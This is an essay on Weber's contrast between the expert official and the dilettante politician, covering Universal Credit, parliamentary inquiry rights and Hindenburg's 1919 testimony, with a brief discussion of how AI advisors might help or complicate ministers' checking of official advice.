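# Weber's expert official and political dilettante as a precedent for AI advisors

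## Politicians who depend on advice they cannot check

Elected politicians decide on pensions, vaccines, warships and computer systems, and their advisers know more than they do about nearly all of these subjects. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) described the politician in this position as a dilettante facing an expert. He used the word neutrally, for someone who must direct trained officials without sharing their training. Since then, scholars have argued about how such a person can govern, and the argument has revived now that people in public office also take advice from artificial intelligence.

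### Who decides and who advises

A minister is the politician in charge of a government department, or of part of one. In Britain the senior ministers are mostly called secretaries of state. Ministers set the department's objectives, approve its main decisions and answer for it in Parliament. The prime minister chooses them from the members of either house. According to *Government ministers*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, prime ministers appoint people to reward them, to build alliances or to signal a change of policy, and sometimes because they have performed well. The guide does not include knowledge of the subject among these reasons. Voters do not select for it either, since they mostly choose between parties and local candidates.

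Permanent officials keep their posts when the government changes. In Weber's model of bureaucracy, officials are appointed for their certified qualifications and make a career of the work, and only the head of the organisation may be elected (Sager and Rosser, 2021, *Weberian Bureaucracy*). The most senior official in a British department is the permanent secretary, who advises the minister and runs the department from day to day. Permanent secretaries also answer to Parliament for the department's money, on four tests: regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility (Institute for Government, *Permanent secretaries*). A permanent secretary who thinks a minister's decision would misuse public money can ask for a "letter of direction", a formal instruction to go ahead anyway.

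The minister has the last word. Under the UK Government's *Ministerial Code*, ministers must give "fair consideration and due weight" to impartial advice from civil servants, but they need not follow it. The Institute for Government noted in a comment on an exams dispute that a minister may override officials, but that if things then go wrong, Parliament and the public are entitled to ask why.

Much of that questioning happens in legislative committees. A committee is a small group of legislators who follow one department or subject, question ministers and officials at hearings, and publish their conclusions. Its members are generally no more expert than the minister and have less direct access to the department's files.

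Some legislatures therefore employ their own specialists in legislative support agencies. The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 to help with budget matters, and the office describes its work as an alternative to the information that Congress gets from the executive branch (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). Its director, Swagel, asked a House subcommittee for $75.8 million for fiscal year 2026, nearly 87 per cent of it for pay and benefits (*Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*). In Britain the National Audit Office examines public spending on Parliament's behalf. It is independent of government, and its head is an officer of the House of Commons. Such agencies provide rival expertise, meaning expert advice from a source that does not answer to the first adviser.

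Appointing ministers who know their subject would help somewhat, but a surgeon who becomes health minister is still a layperson on hospital building contracts or software for patient records. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the general reason. No one can check everything they believe, because they believe too much and the evidence is too plentiful and too often accessible only to people with long training.

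### Reliance and dependence

Suppose officials tell a minister that a new computer system for paying benefits will cost £2 billion and take three years. She has no training in software. She accepts the estimate and announces the project.

What else the minister could have done determines whether she has a problem. Reliance is acting on advice that one could check, or have checked, with reasonable effort or expense. Dependence is acting on advice that one can neither check nor do without. (Hardwig's "epistemic dependence" covers both.) A minister who cannot test the estimate but is free to keep the old system is therefore not dependent on it, but she would be if her government had promised the new benefit in this parliament.

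She could check the parts of the estimate that any competent outsider can judge: the number of claimants, the going rate for programmers, and how long comparable systems took to build. She could send these to the finance ministry or a firm of consultants. She could also ask her special adviser, a political appointee who leaves office when she does, to find someone to look for flaws in them. The special adviser is at least on her side, though not necessarily neutral. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, the civil service code must require objectivity and impartiality of civil servants but need not require them of special advisers.

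This kind of check takes some weeks and a fee. If an outside review cost, for illustration, £2 million, that would be a thousandth of the budget. The review would pay for itself if it cut the expected overspend by more than its fee, so a minister would have little excuse for not commissioning one.

Other parts of the estimate rest on facts inside the department, such as whether the rules of the new benefit are settled enough to program, whether the suppliers' progress reports match the work, and whether the people writing the code believe the date can be met. An outsider can learn these things only with access to the building and only if the staff talk freely. The fee for such a review matters less than its other drawbacks. The review takes up part of the three years, it may leak, and it shows the officials whose help she needs next week that she doubts their word.

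She has one more resource, which is to judge the advisers instead of the advice. Hardwig had held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. He listed five places to look for them:

- the arguments that the experts bring for their own views and against their rivals'
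- whether further experts agree
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track record

The minister can use most of this list without learning to program. She can ask how the department's last few large systems compared with what was promised, and who in the department would suffer if the honest answer were five years.

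Goldman's layperson hears two experts disagree, but a minister often hears only a department's agreed line and so has no debate to watch. Counting how many experts agree also helps little when their views are not independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Similarly, a minister might hear three contractors endorse the department's date because all three worked from the department's plan.

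### A real case: Universal Credit

Universal Credit, a British benefit that replaces six older ones, is a close counterpart to this example. It needed a large new computer system. In November 2010 the government promised that claims would start in October 2013 and that every household would be transferred by October 2017. In 2011 the department put the investment at £2.2 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Rolling out Universal Credit* (2018). The last transfers slipped to 2026, almost nine years late according to *From disaster to completion* (Timmins, 2026), a history of the programme.

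By September 2013 the Universal Credit programme had been through a dozen separate reviews. But *Universal Credit* (National Audit Office, 2013) found that by January of that year the department had not fully carried out 67 per cent of the recommendations it had received in 2012. It also described what earlier reviewers had called a "good news" culture, in which staff did not discuss risks openly. The report drew on work by PwC, which found that ministers had too little information to judge whether contracts were worth the money before approving them. Checks were also weak at lower levels, where six project leads had, on average, three days to check 1,500 timesheets.

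The review that finally exposed the problems took place over two weeks in January 2013. Reviewers usually read the documents and interviewed senior staff. This time they also went to Warrington, where some of the teams building the software worked, spoke to people one at a time and promised not to attribute what they said. Tom Loosemore, who led the visit, told Timmins that some of them burst into tears with relief at being able to tell someone. One young man from a supplier begged Loosemore not to put the system online because its security was a disaster. The government halted the programme and restarted it almost from scratch.

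The check took two weeks, a short time for a programme of this size. The authority to walk in and the ability to protect those who talked made it possible, but it still came more than two years after the promise. By April 2013 the department had spent £303 million on IT. It soon identified £34 million of the resulting assets as worthless, based on a self-assessment it had asked its own suppliers to make. By late 2014 it had written off or written down a total of about £130 million.

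Members of the House of Commons committee on work and pensions were less able than the ministers to check what they were told. The secretary of state, Iain Duncan Smith, appeared before them in July 2013 and did not mention the restart. They learned of it in September, when the National Audit Office, which has access to departmental papers, published its findings. That day Duncan Smith still told the Commons that the programme would arrive on time and on budget. The committee could ask any question, but without the department's papers it could not tell whether an answer was complete.

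### Ignorance, agreement and capture

A minister can know a policy well and still depend on advisers. David Freud, a minister in the same department, had helped to design Universal Credit before he took office and knew the scheme about as well as anyone in politics. Early on he asked anxious questions about the security of an online system and, by his own account, got no rapid answers. He was dependent because the people building the system had the answers. The minister in the invented example might know far less than Freud and yet rely on her officials without depending on them, provided that she could send in a team like Loosemore's and act on what it found.

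A habit of agreeing with officials does not prove anything either. If their advice is good, a sensible minister will accept most of it, so counting accepted recommendations cannot distinguish a minister who could have caught a mistake from one who could not. The test is whether she would have discovered the error before she signed if the true figures had been £4 billion and six years.

Capture is also different from dependence. A politician or public body is captured when it serves an outside interest, such as that of software suppliers, instead of the public's, whereas it is dependent when it cannot check the advice it receives. A captured minister may understand every line of the contract. On Universal Credit, where the department had very weak control over its suppliers, PwC's reviewers compared a sample of invoices with timesheets and found no evidence of improper charging, although the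 timesheets were incomplete. This limited evidence suggests that the department depended on suppliers it could not supervise, but that they did not cheat it. The two faults do reinforce each other, since a politician who cannot check advice will not notice when it starts to favour the adviser's interest.

### Ruling in name only, or ruling badly

The democratic worry is that a minister who depends on her officials may rule in name only. Voters control a department through the politician at its head. If she can only sign what officials put in front of her, voting her out changes little about what the department does. She still takes the blame. Caroline Spelman, a former environment secretary, told the Institute for Government that "the secretary of state carries all the responsibility". It is odd to hold a minister responsible for mistakes she could not have detected.

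Against this stands the plain fact that the experts usually do know more. A minister who throws out the three-year estimate because she dislikes it has not escaped dependence in any useful sense; she has swapped an informed guess for an uninformed one. Officials also remember what the last attempt got wrong, and ministers come and go. One official, Neil Couling, ran Universal Credit for a decade from 2014 while ten secretaries of state passed through the department. (Permanence is not guaranteed, though. In the four years before Couling there had been one secretary of state and five officials in charge.)

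The October 2013 date shows how hard it can be to tell which of the two failures has occurred. Duncan Smith insists that the civil service gave him the timetable. Civil servants and his own adviser, Stephen Brien, insist that it was political, because the new benefit had to be running before the next election so that a later government would not cancel it. One senior official recalled that when Duncan Smith was told the work might take eight to ten years, he would reply that they did not have that long. If the minister is right, he trusted a bad estimate that he could not test. If the officials are right, he overrode sound advice. The National Audit Office could not settle the matter because the department could not explain how it had chosen the date or whether anyone had assessed that it was feasible. Without a record of that decision, Parliament cannot know whom to hold to account.

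### Why the problem returns with AI

An AI advisor is an AI system that researches, summarises, drafts or recommends for someone who holds public office. Legislators' staff, ministers and officials already use such systems, which bear on Weber's problem because they can make expert advice easier to check. The minister with the £2 billion estimate could give one the department's business case and every published audit of earlier government computer projects, and ask which assumptions look weakest. She would have an answer in minutes, without paying a consultant or telling her officials that she doubts them. If the answer is good, some of her dependence on those officials becomes reliance.

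A politician who asks an AI to check her officials' estimate may be no better able to judge its answer than theirs. She then has a second adviser she cannot check, and perhaps a new dependence on the company that built it. If her officials drafted the estimate with the same system, the second opinion is hardly independent. An AI advisor also works from the material it is given. Anyone senior enough could get the business case for Universal Credit by asking for it, but the staff at Warrington revealed what they knew only after someone went there and promised not to name them.

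## Weber's case that officials know more than their political masters

The people at Warrington knew things about the software that they could only have learned by working on it. Weber called the official's version of this service knowledge (*Dienstwissen*), the knowledge of facts and files that comes only with the post. He distinguished it from specialist knowledge (*Fachwissen*), which comes from training. Officials have both, and he argued that this normally gives them the upper hand over the people who are supposed to direct them.

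Weber made the argument in two places. The bureaucracy chapter of his posthumous treatise *Economy and Society* (English edition by Roth and Wittich, 1968) covers every kind of government from ancient Egypt onwards. "Parliament and Government in Germany under a New Political Order", in his *Political Writings*, is about wartime Germany. It began as newspaper articles in 1917 and became a pamphlet in 1918, after trouble with the censor. According to Beetham's *Max Weber and the Theory of Modern Politics* (1974), the treatise describes bureaucracy as an abstract model, largely cut off from politics, and only the political writings bring out its limits. Someone who reads only the treatise could easily conclude that officials are unbeatable, which Weber did not believe.

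### What officials know

Weber's career official works full time at one specialised job, following general rules and using written files. He gains specialist knowledge through prescribed training with an examination, and deepens it through long practice in a narrow field. He can also check the files to see what the office decided before and on what grounds.

Weber pointed out that a leading minister is formally an official, with a salary and a pension, but is the only one who needs no qualification based on training. Under the old Prussian rules, a man could become minister of culture without having attended a university, while his senior advisers had to have passed the prescribed examinations. They naturally understood the technical problems far better than he did. Weber found this reasonable because the minister's job was to test the specialists' proposals against political aims, and Weber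 did not consider choosing those aims a matter of expertise. The minister's role was much like that of a company's board, which chooses the managers and gives them economic directives without having the technical expertise to run the business itself.

So Weber objected to the gap only where the politician has no way to close it when it matters. Whether there is a way depends on the kind of knowledge. An outsider can acquire specialist knowledge, or hire someone who has it. Weber's example was Eugen Richter, a liberal member of the Reichstag (the German parliament), who could trace the war minister's spending down to the last canteen. Men in the war ministry often told Weber that they admired this, though it annoyed them. But Richter's skill depended on having a budget to read. A politician cannot learn the contents of a closed file through hard work, and Weber concluded that a politician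 who can get the facts only through an official's good will cannot control what that official does.

Weber made an exception for business, where he thought firms could know more than officials. An official suffers nothing for an error in official statistics, whereas a miscalculation can ruin a firm, so firms take more care to know the facts of their own trade. They can also hide those facts more safely in their books than a ministry can in its files. Officials who try to regulate an industry may therefore be the dilettantes. The department that ran Universal Credit similarly knew less than its software suppliers, and its ministers were one step further removed from that knowledge.

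### Why they keep it secret

Officials can widen their advantage over politicians by withholding what they know. Weber accepted that some secrecy is necessary, because diplomats and generals face foreign opponents and firms face competitors. In 1917 he called it a scandal that hundreds of people had learned of confidential diplomatic and military matters through discussions in a Reichstag committee.

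He thought that official secrecy nevertheless reached far beyond such cases because officials had an interest in power. A junior official's superior can see the same papers and correct him. The heads of the administration have only politicians and the public above them, who cannot see the papers unless someone shows them. Secrecy therefore removes control where decisions are most political. For the same reason, he wrote, officials prefer a badly informed parliament, at least while its ignorance does not hurt their own interests. They resist its attempts to gather information for itself, including any right of inquiry, which would give it the legal power to summon officials, question them and see files.

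*Weber*, a comment in Harper's (2009), used this passage to criticize claims of state secrecy in Washington, and added that such claims more often than not hide foolish, corrupt or criminal acts. Weber's passage does not make that claim. In the English translation printed there, officials also act from "a pure lust for power", but the German is *sicherer Machtinstinkt*, a sure instinct for power. The difference matters because an honest and competent official also has reason to prefer that nobody second-guesses him.

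Weber did not survey what German ministries kept secret or why. He inferred that their secrecy was excessive from the officials' motive and from the evasive, sometimes insulting answers that administrative chiefs gave to members of parliament. He also left out a legitimate reason for confidentiality. Advisers may be franker with a minister if they know their words will not appear in a newspaper, and the promise of anonymity had the same effect at Warrington. Some secrecy can help politicians learn what is going on, but that would not justify hiding the facts from the minister or from a parliamentary committee that could keep a confidence.

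### Why nobody can do without them

Weber thought the ruler of a modern state could not hope to dismiss all the officials he distrusts, because daily life depends on their work and untrained people cannot take it over at short notice. If the administration stops, the result is chaos. He claimed that bureaucracy in China, Egypt, the late Roman Empire and Byzantium disappeared only along with the whole culture that supported it. An invading army replaces only the people at the top of the local administration and lets the rest carry on.

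Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who created the German Empire, learned this himself. Over many years he had removed every independent statesman among his ministers and made the rest wholly dependent on him. When he left office in 1890, he was surprised to see them carry on with their work as if a minor figure had been replaced.

The same examples can support the opposite conclusion. Officials who serve an invader as smoothly as they served the old government do little to obstruct whoever holds the top posts, and Weber said that the apparatus works easily for anybody who knows how to gain control of it. Although a ruler needs officials, he can manage without almost any particular one.

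### Whether knowledge amounts to power

Weber concluded that the political master is always in the position of a "dilettante facing the expert", whether the master is a king, an elected president, a parliament or a whole people voting in referendums. He wrote that the power of a fully developed bureaucracy is "overtowering" under normal conditions.

Weber argued that being indispensable does not by itself give officials power. Some socialists believed that workers would gain power because the economy could not run without them. Weber replied that slave economies could not run without slaves, who had no power at all. He therefore left open whether the power of officials was growing in any particular country.

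Control over information is the most likely difference between the official and the slave. A landowner can see for himself whether his slaves have ploughed the field, but a minister must usually ask his officials whether they have carried out a law. On this reading, officials have less power where outsiders can see the results of their work, as when pensions arrive late.

Politicians have power over officials too, since they can often appoint, promote and dismiss them. Weber thought a modern monarch much stronger against his officials than a feudal lord had been against his vassals, because others were always waiting for promotion and few officials could afford to lose their salaries. Only those with money or powerful friends could defy him for long. Weber's example was the "canal rebels", conservative Prussian officials who had opposed their king's plans for a canal. Parliaments can refuse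 money, which Weber called their decisive instrument. But he also wrote that when a parliament can do nothing except refuse, the heads of the administration treat it as a nuisance and tell it as little as they can. Politicians can punish officials with dismissals and budget cuts, but they still need information to know whom to punish and for what.

How much such weapons achieve depends on the constitution. Treiber (2025), in *Democracy, Law, and Administration. After Weber and Kelsen*, recalls a comparison of Germany and the United States that the political scientist Fritz Scharpf published in 1970. German law is meant to settle the right decision in advance, and courts then check whether the official reached it. American law more often gives an agency a problem to solve and regulates the procedure, requiring the agency to notify the people affected, hear them and decide on the record. American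 agencies therefore have more freedom, but they must consider what politicians want because politicians may intervene at any time. Scharpf concluded that elected politicians keep the key positions in the American system, while courts and legally trained officials have taken them over in the German one. His comparison concerns legal arrangements and does not measure who gets their way, but it suggests that Weber's word "overtowering" partly reflects conditions in Germany, where he lived.

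Officials also disagree with one another, and early modern princes exploited this. As Weber described it, a prince who felt himself becoming a dilettante would sit with a council in which the responsible experts submitted written opinions and other members gave reasoned votes. He used one expert to check another, then decided. The procedure was slow, and single ministers replaced it once rulers wanted quick decisions and a united front against parliament.

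Quarrels between officials do not automatically inform the person above them. Government departments in Tsarist Russia were constantly at war with one another, and so were those in Germany, but Weber thought that these struggles were largely about personal rivalries and ministerial posts. The princes' councils worked better because the experts had to argue about the decision itself, in front of the man who would make it. (Economists have since built formal models of what a layperson can learn from biased experts.)

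### Why the absolute monarch is weakest

Weber thought that a king who answers to nobody has less control over his officials than a politician who might lose the next vote. Frederick the Great, who ruled Prussia from 1740 to 1786, issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but according to Weber his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante.

An absolute monarch gets his information only from the administration. If he doubts one official's report, he asks another official to report on it, so he still depends on the administration. No opposition party or free press tells him what his officials have left out. A constitutional king is better off because he can hear some public criticism of his officials.

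A parliamentary leader also has the advantage of having fought for his position, which takes years of recruiting allies, testing opponents and finding out what people want from him. Weber observed that a monarch inherits his crown without learning any of this, and is seldom an expert in anything except perhaps military matters. The monarch's officials can flatter him by letting him change his leading minister whenever he likes, while they govern under cover of his name.

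Weber's argument about information is persuasive, but his examples are weaker. The landowners who would have lost their serfs had their own reasons to obstruct Frederick's decrees, so the officials' superior knowledge does not fully explain the failure. Weber also argued that kings gain power by accepting parliamentary forms, and he cited Edward VII of Britain, whom he credited with assembling a worldwide coalition, and Leopold II of Belgium, who acquired a vast colony. But until 1908 Leopold held the Congo as his personal possession and ruled it absolutely, outside the control of the Belgian parliament.

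### The official obeys and the politician resigns

Weber thought politicians and officials need opposite kinds of honour, so he did not want politicians to become more like officials. An official who receives an order he thinks wrong should object. If his superior insists, the official's honour lies in carrying it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. In his January 1919 lecture on politics as a vocation, Weber said that the whole apparatus would fall apart without this self-denial. He thought the official should administer impartially, "without anger and prejudice", and stay out of the fight for power.

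Weber thought a politician who simply obeyed, as an official should, would deserve contempt. A politician's job is to take sides and fight, and he is personally responsible for the results. He may compromise on small things to secure larger ones, but if his master, whether a king or the voters, denies him something essential, he must be able to say that he will resign unless he gets it. He cannot excuse himself afterwards by saying he was following instructions. Weber therefore thought that people with the best qualities of an official make bad politicians, because the obedience expected of an official lets a leader escape responsibility. This implies a division of labour in which politicians choose the ends and experts find the means, which later writers called decisionism.

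This ethic fits awkwardly with the rest of Weber's argument. An official who obeys as though convinced does not shelve his king's decrees or keep parliament ignorant to protect his own freedom. Both accounts can be true, because the ethic describes how officials ought to behave, while the account of secrecy describes how they do behave when nobody can check them. But a politician who relies on the ethic alone is trusting officials to follow it without checking that they do.

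### Officials in politicians' posts

Weber's main example of confusing the two roles was Germany. He wrote that it had the best civil and military officials in the world, and that since 1890 officials had also been its political leaders. He blamed Bismarck, who had tolerated no independent power beside him, broken up the one strong party that supported him, and left behind a parliament that decided very little.

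After that, ministerial posts went either to officials at the top of their careers or to people with the right acquaintances at court. Parliament could not lead ambitious men to power, so many went into business instead. The constitution also barred members of the Reichstag from sitting in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states through which the government acted. A party leader who accepted high office therefore had to give up his Reichstag seat and lost his influence over his party.

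The harm appeared in foreign policy. In January 1896 Kaiser Wilhelm II sent a telegram to Paul Kruger, president of the Transvaal in southern Africa, congratulating him on defeating the Jameson raid, an armed attempt to overthrow his government. Weber thought the Kaiser's anger was justified. A firm protest through diplomatic channels might have won something from London, perhaps even a settlement of German and British interests in Africa. Publishing the telegram made the matter one of national honour, so neither side could easily give way. Weber saw the same mistake in later episodes, including the Moroccan crisis. In each case he criticised the leading ministers, who had arranged or tolerated the publication of the Kaiser's personal views and then stayed in office. He argued that a politician would have insisted that the monarch take his advice before any publication, and would have resigned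 if the monarch refused.

Weber found what he called practical proof in Georg Michaelis, an able official who became chancellor in July 1917 and was out of office by November. "Proof" is too strong a word for one short wartime chancellorship. The diplomatic failures also have other possible causes, including an impulsive Kaiser whom a politician might not have restrained either. Bismarck is another difficulty for the argument, since he dominated officials for decades while keeping parliament weak. Weber answered that even a lucky country gets such a genius only once every few hundred years, and that its institutions have to work with ordinary people in between.

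Weber also wrote that rule by officials was not neutral. In Prussia, he said, a district superintendent had to be a Conservative. When such officials said they stood above the parties, they were in practice keeping one party's people in power.

### How separate the two roles are

Weber's two kinds of honour describe ideal figures, and later researchers asked how far real officials and politicians resemble them. The best-known study is *Bureaucrats and Politicians in Western Democracies* (1981), by the political scientists Joel Aberbach, Robert Putnam and Bert Rockman. It rests on interviews with about 700 senior officials and 600 politicians in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The authors compared the answers with four pictures of how the work might be divided:

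- Politicians make policy and officials carry it out.
- Both make policy, but officials contribute facts and politicians contribute interests and values.
- Both make policy and both deal with interests. Politicians bring energy and speak for broad, unorganised groups, while officials look for workable balances among organised ones.
- The two roles merge, so that it is hard to tell an official from a politician.

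Senior officials plainly helped make policy as well as carry it out, and many of them bargained with interest groups as a normal part of the job. But their role remained distinct from that of politicians, who were more partisan and more drawn to large ideals, while officials were more cautious and more attached to gradual change. The roles overlapped much more in the United States than in Europe.

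Treiber cites this study among several that, in his view, have discredited Weber's idea of the neutral civil servant. He adds that research on German ministries found that ministers very rarely gave orders to their specialists and instead worked out programmes and bills with them in conversation.

Interviews show how people see their own work but not who prevailed in a particular decision, so these findings do little to weaken Weber's claim that officials know more than politicians. They do undermine his hope that politicians alone can choose the aims. If a senior official has already struck a balance between, say, farmers and water companies before the minister sees the file, the political choice looks to her like technical advice, and she may not realise there was anything to decide. She could discover the choice by talking to her specialists, if she knows enough to ask what they gave up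 to reach the compromise.

### When officials resist

The argument so far assumes that politicians should prevail over officials. There is a serious case that they sometimes should not, because officials who know the subject protect the public when they delay or block a reckless minister. Weber's own observations support this. If the bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control of it, including an enemy, then perfectly obedient officials are dangerous whenever the wrong person is in charge. The Kaiser's public statements did lasting harm partly because the people around him did not stop them.

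Frederick's decrees show how resistance by officials can do harm. Officials who ignored them thwarted a reform, and Prussia did not decree the general abolition of serfdom until 1807, more than twenty years after the king's death. Officials can use their knowledge of procedure to block good measures as well as bad ones. Voters cannot remove them for it, and if officials obstruct in secret, nobody outside can tell which kind of measure they have blocked.

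Open objection avoids much of this trouble. A British permanent secretary can ask the minister for a letter of direction, which comes close to Weber's rule that the official should protest and then obey. The letter also puts on record that the minister went ahead against advice. Having to sign one may make a minister who is bluffing reconsider, and does little harm to one who is right. It cannot stop a minister determined to do harm by lawful means. Weber left it to other politicians to stop such a minister, which they can do only if they find out in time.

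## Weber's remedy: parliament's right to question officials

In Weber's Germany, members of parliament had no dependable way to get information from officials in time. The Reichstag could debate, complain, amend the government's bills and refuse it money, but it could not compel an official to appear, put a witness on oath or inspect a file. Nor could members remove a government that answered them badly, because until a reform in October 1918 the chancellor needed the Kaiser's confidence but not the Reichstag's. Weber wrote that the constitution condemned the Reichstag to "amateurish stupidity". His remedy was a right of inquiry, which he called an outwardly modest change, but he thought no other attempt to strengthen parliament would work without it.

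### Powers against two kinds of knowledge

Specialist knowledge comes from training, so a committee can counter it with outsiders who have the same training. Weber proposed cross-examination under oath before a parliamentary commission, with experts taking part and the department's officials summoned to attend. An official would then have to defend his estimate in front of people who could have made it themselves. Weber thought it a matter of luck whether a member could get such information privately, for example from an engineer he knew. Private information also gives the department no chance to reply.

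Outside experts do not know what is in the department's files, so Weber wanted parliament to counter officials' service knowledge through access to the files, inspections on the spot and, in extreme cases, testimony under oath from the people involved. The visit to Warrington was such an inspection, although reviewers inside government carried it out. These powers also weaken official secrecy, because an official who must answer can no longer choose what parliament learns.

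Weber wanted politicians only to be able to establish the facts of a particular case when they had reason to doubt what they had heard. He did not expect any of this to make them the equals of their officials.

### Used rarely, learned daily

Weber expected inquiries to be uncommon, since members had too much other work to produce vast studies. He called the right a "rod of chastisement", whose mere existence would make the heads of the administration explain themselves, so that parliament seldom had to use it. An official who may later have to produce the file has a reason to answer fully now. Tax audits work similarly, since a few are enough if everyone knows that one is possible. Because the right can work without being used, it is hard to evaluate. A lack of inquiries may mean that officials are frank or that members are timid.

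The daily work would fall to standing committees, which would follow a department continuously and report to the public. Weber expected them to train leaders too, because committee work, unlike speechmaking, requires a politician to learn how officials apply a law. He claimed that no significant English parliamentary leader had risen without this training. Bruhns (2019), in *Le paradoxe de la « fabrique des hommes politiques »*, traces Weber's view of party leaders to their exclusion from political responsibility in Germany from Bismarck's time until 1918. Because these leaders never expected to govern, they had little reason to learn how. Weber warned that if parliament stayed powerless, the parties would use the new committees to win small favours for their clients, and the committees would merely hinder the administration.

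Weber's evidence from England is thin. He credited committee inquiries with much of the integrity of English officials and the political education of the English public. But he made no comparison that would separate the effect of inquiries from that of other influences, such as ministers' risk of losing office.

### Testing knowledge by argument

In *Max Weber, Parliamentarism and the Rhetorical Culture of Politics*, the political scientist Kari Palonen (2004) uses Weber's philosophy of science to explain why a layperson's questions should trouble an expert. He attributes to Weber a "parliamentary theory of knowledge", in which the human sciences depend on competition between points of view. He connects Weber's 1904 account of scientific objectivity with the demand in the 1918 pamphlet that parliament control what officials claim to know. On this reading, a ministry's description of a situation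 is one view among several, and parliament tests it as it would test a bill, by having members argue for and against it.

Suppose an official reports that a railway line is uneconomic. His figures may be correct, but a member of parliament who knows no accounting can still ask which passengers the ministry counted, over how many years, and what closure would cost the towns along the line. The official's training gives him no special authority to decide which of these matters most. Haapala and Palonen (2025) apply the same model to officials who claim a monopoly on interpreting the current situation. They argue that politicians are responsible for judging both the situation and the alternatives.

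This explains well how someone can question an expert without becoming one, but not why Weber insisted on sworn testimony and access to files. He thought that members who criticise without knowing the facts produce only uninformed demagogy or routine, ineffective complaint. Members can argue about the railway for a week and learn nothing if the ministry withholds the passenger count. They also need a committee member who wants to argue against the ministry.

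### A right for the minority

Constitutional lawyers objected that a majority could refuse to hold an inquiry, or arrange one so that it reached no unwelcome conclusion. Weber took this seriously and proposed giving a minority of, say, one hundred members, about a quarter of the Reichstag's 397, a legal right to demand an inquiry. The minority should also have the right to sit on the committee, ask questions and submit its own report. In England, he noted, only the parties' courtesy to one another had protected the minority. He also wanted to protect legitimate secrets, and thought a small committee bound to confidentiality should handle the most sensitive matters.

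The Weimar constitution of 1919 set a lower threshold for demanding an inquiry than Weber had. Under Article 34, translated in the Constitute Project's *Germany (Prussia) 1919 Historical* (1919), a fifth of the members could require the Reichstag to appoint an investigating committee. The committee had to take any evidence that it or those members thought necessary. It sat in public unless two thirds of its members voted otherwise, and the authorities had to hand over their records on request. Röben (2002), in *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities*, presents Weber's argument as the background to Article 34 and finds no equivalent of the minority's right in other European parliamentary systems. Weber had also taken part unofficially in the talks on the constitution, so his influence is plausible but unproven.

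West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 keeps the right in Article 44 but requires a quarter of the members to demand an inquiry. According to Röben, the drafting committee raised the figure because radical parties had abused inquiries in the Weimar years. A higher threshold can also shut out an honest opposition. Between 2013 and 2017 the governing coalition held more than three quarters of the seats in the Bundestag, today's federal parliament, so the Bundestag temporarily let 120 members demand an inquiry. Three of the five inquiries in that term began at the minority's request. Germany's state parliaments set their own thresholds. The Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, which has 101 members, has considered a bill to raise its requirement from 21 signatures to a quarter of the members, or 26.

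The two sides in an inquiry have also changed since Weber, who imagined an elected parliament questioning officials who answered to a monarch. A modern German government depends on a parliamentary majority, which has strong reason to protect it, so the Federal Constitutional Court now treats inquiry mainly as a right of the opposition. In Berlin's state parliament, the Greens and the Left obtained an inquiry into public project grants in December 2025. The two governing parties held five of the committee's nine seats, according to the membership listed by the Verfassungsgerichtshof Berlin, the state's constitutional court.

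The right to start an inquiry is of little use to a minority that cannot choose the witnesses. Röben describes a case in which the Social Democrats and Greens set up an inquiry into party funding after Helmut Kohl's government lost office. Kohl's party, by then in opposition, asked the committee to examine the Social Democrats' property and newspaper interests as well, and the majority refused. In April 2002 the court ruled that a qualified minority has a right to have its evidence heard unless the majority can give comprehensible reasons against it. The general refusal to look into the Social Democrats' finances was therefore unconstitutional, but the majority was entitled not to call Chancellor Gerhard Schröder because the minority had not given enough reasons to call him.

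The court had also held earlier that the executive may withhold evidence about decisions still in progress, but generally not about past ones. One exception came in 2016, when it let the federal government withhold from an inquiry the lists of search terms that the US National Security Agency had supplied to German intelligence. The general rule protects frank discussion inside government, but it means that parliament often learns how a decision went wrong only after the money has been spent.

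### Hindenburg before the committee

Parliament soon used its new right to question a very difficult witness. In August 1919 the National Assembly, which had just adopted the constitution, set up a committee to find out how the war began, why it lasted so long and why Germany lost. Members could summon any German and inspect official files. On 18 November they questioned Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, who had led the army's high command from 1916, and his deputy, Erich Ludendorff.

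The committee had prepared well. Papers Past's *Hindenburg Speaks*, a January 1920 newspaper report, lists six written questions about the decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917, which helped bring the United States into the war. The committee drew on Hindenburg's own telegram, an admiralty memorandum and Ludendorff's memoirs. One question was whether the high command had known of the German ambassador's reports from Washington when it made the decision. Another was whether the high command had assumed that Britain could be forced to make peace by July 1917.

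Hindenburg arrived with a mounted escort, to an ovation from the crowd. The chairman, Georg Gothein, tried to have him answer the questions one at a time, but Hindenburg said he had to take them together, according to another press report, Papers Past's *The Sharp Weapon*. He then read out a statement he had written with Ludendorff and Karl Helfferich, a former vice-chancellor. It blamed the defeat on party interests at home and revolutionaries in the forces. He said an English general had rightly observed that the German army "was stabbed in the back".

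*Paul von Hindenburg's Testimony before the Parliamentary Investigatory Committee* (1919), an English excerpt from the official record, shows Gothein trying to stop Hindenburg. Gothein protested that Hindenburg had offered a value judgment. Later Gothein rang his bell amid shouting, then asked Hindenburg to continue. Hindenburg finished his statement and walked out, despite a threat to hold him in contempt.

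The claim was false. The supposed English remark came from a newspaper report that had misquoted a British general's articles. But the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Hindenburg Spreads “Stab-in-the-Back” Myth* explains that military leaders had hidden the collapse at the front from the population during the war. Many Germans therefore had no reason to expect defeat and were ready to believe in treachery. The hearing gave that story publicity and an official setting.

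The questioning produced some facts. Hindenburg said that he and Ludendorff had considered the submarine campaign essential to relieve the western front. Ludendorff had written that the government never asked for a delay at a meeting on 29 January 1917, but the former chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had testified that he did. Pressed on the contradiction, Bethmann Hollweg said he had asked an admiral, who told him a delay was impossible. That answer is useful to historians, but it did not change the story that newspapers took from the hearing.

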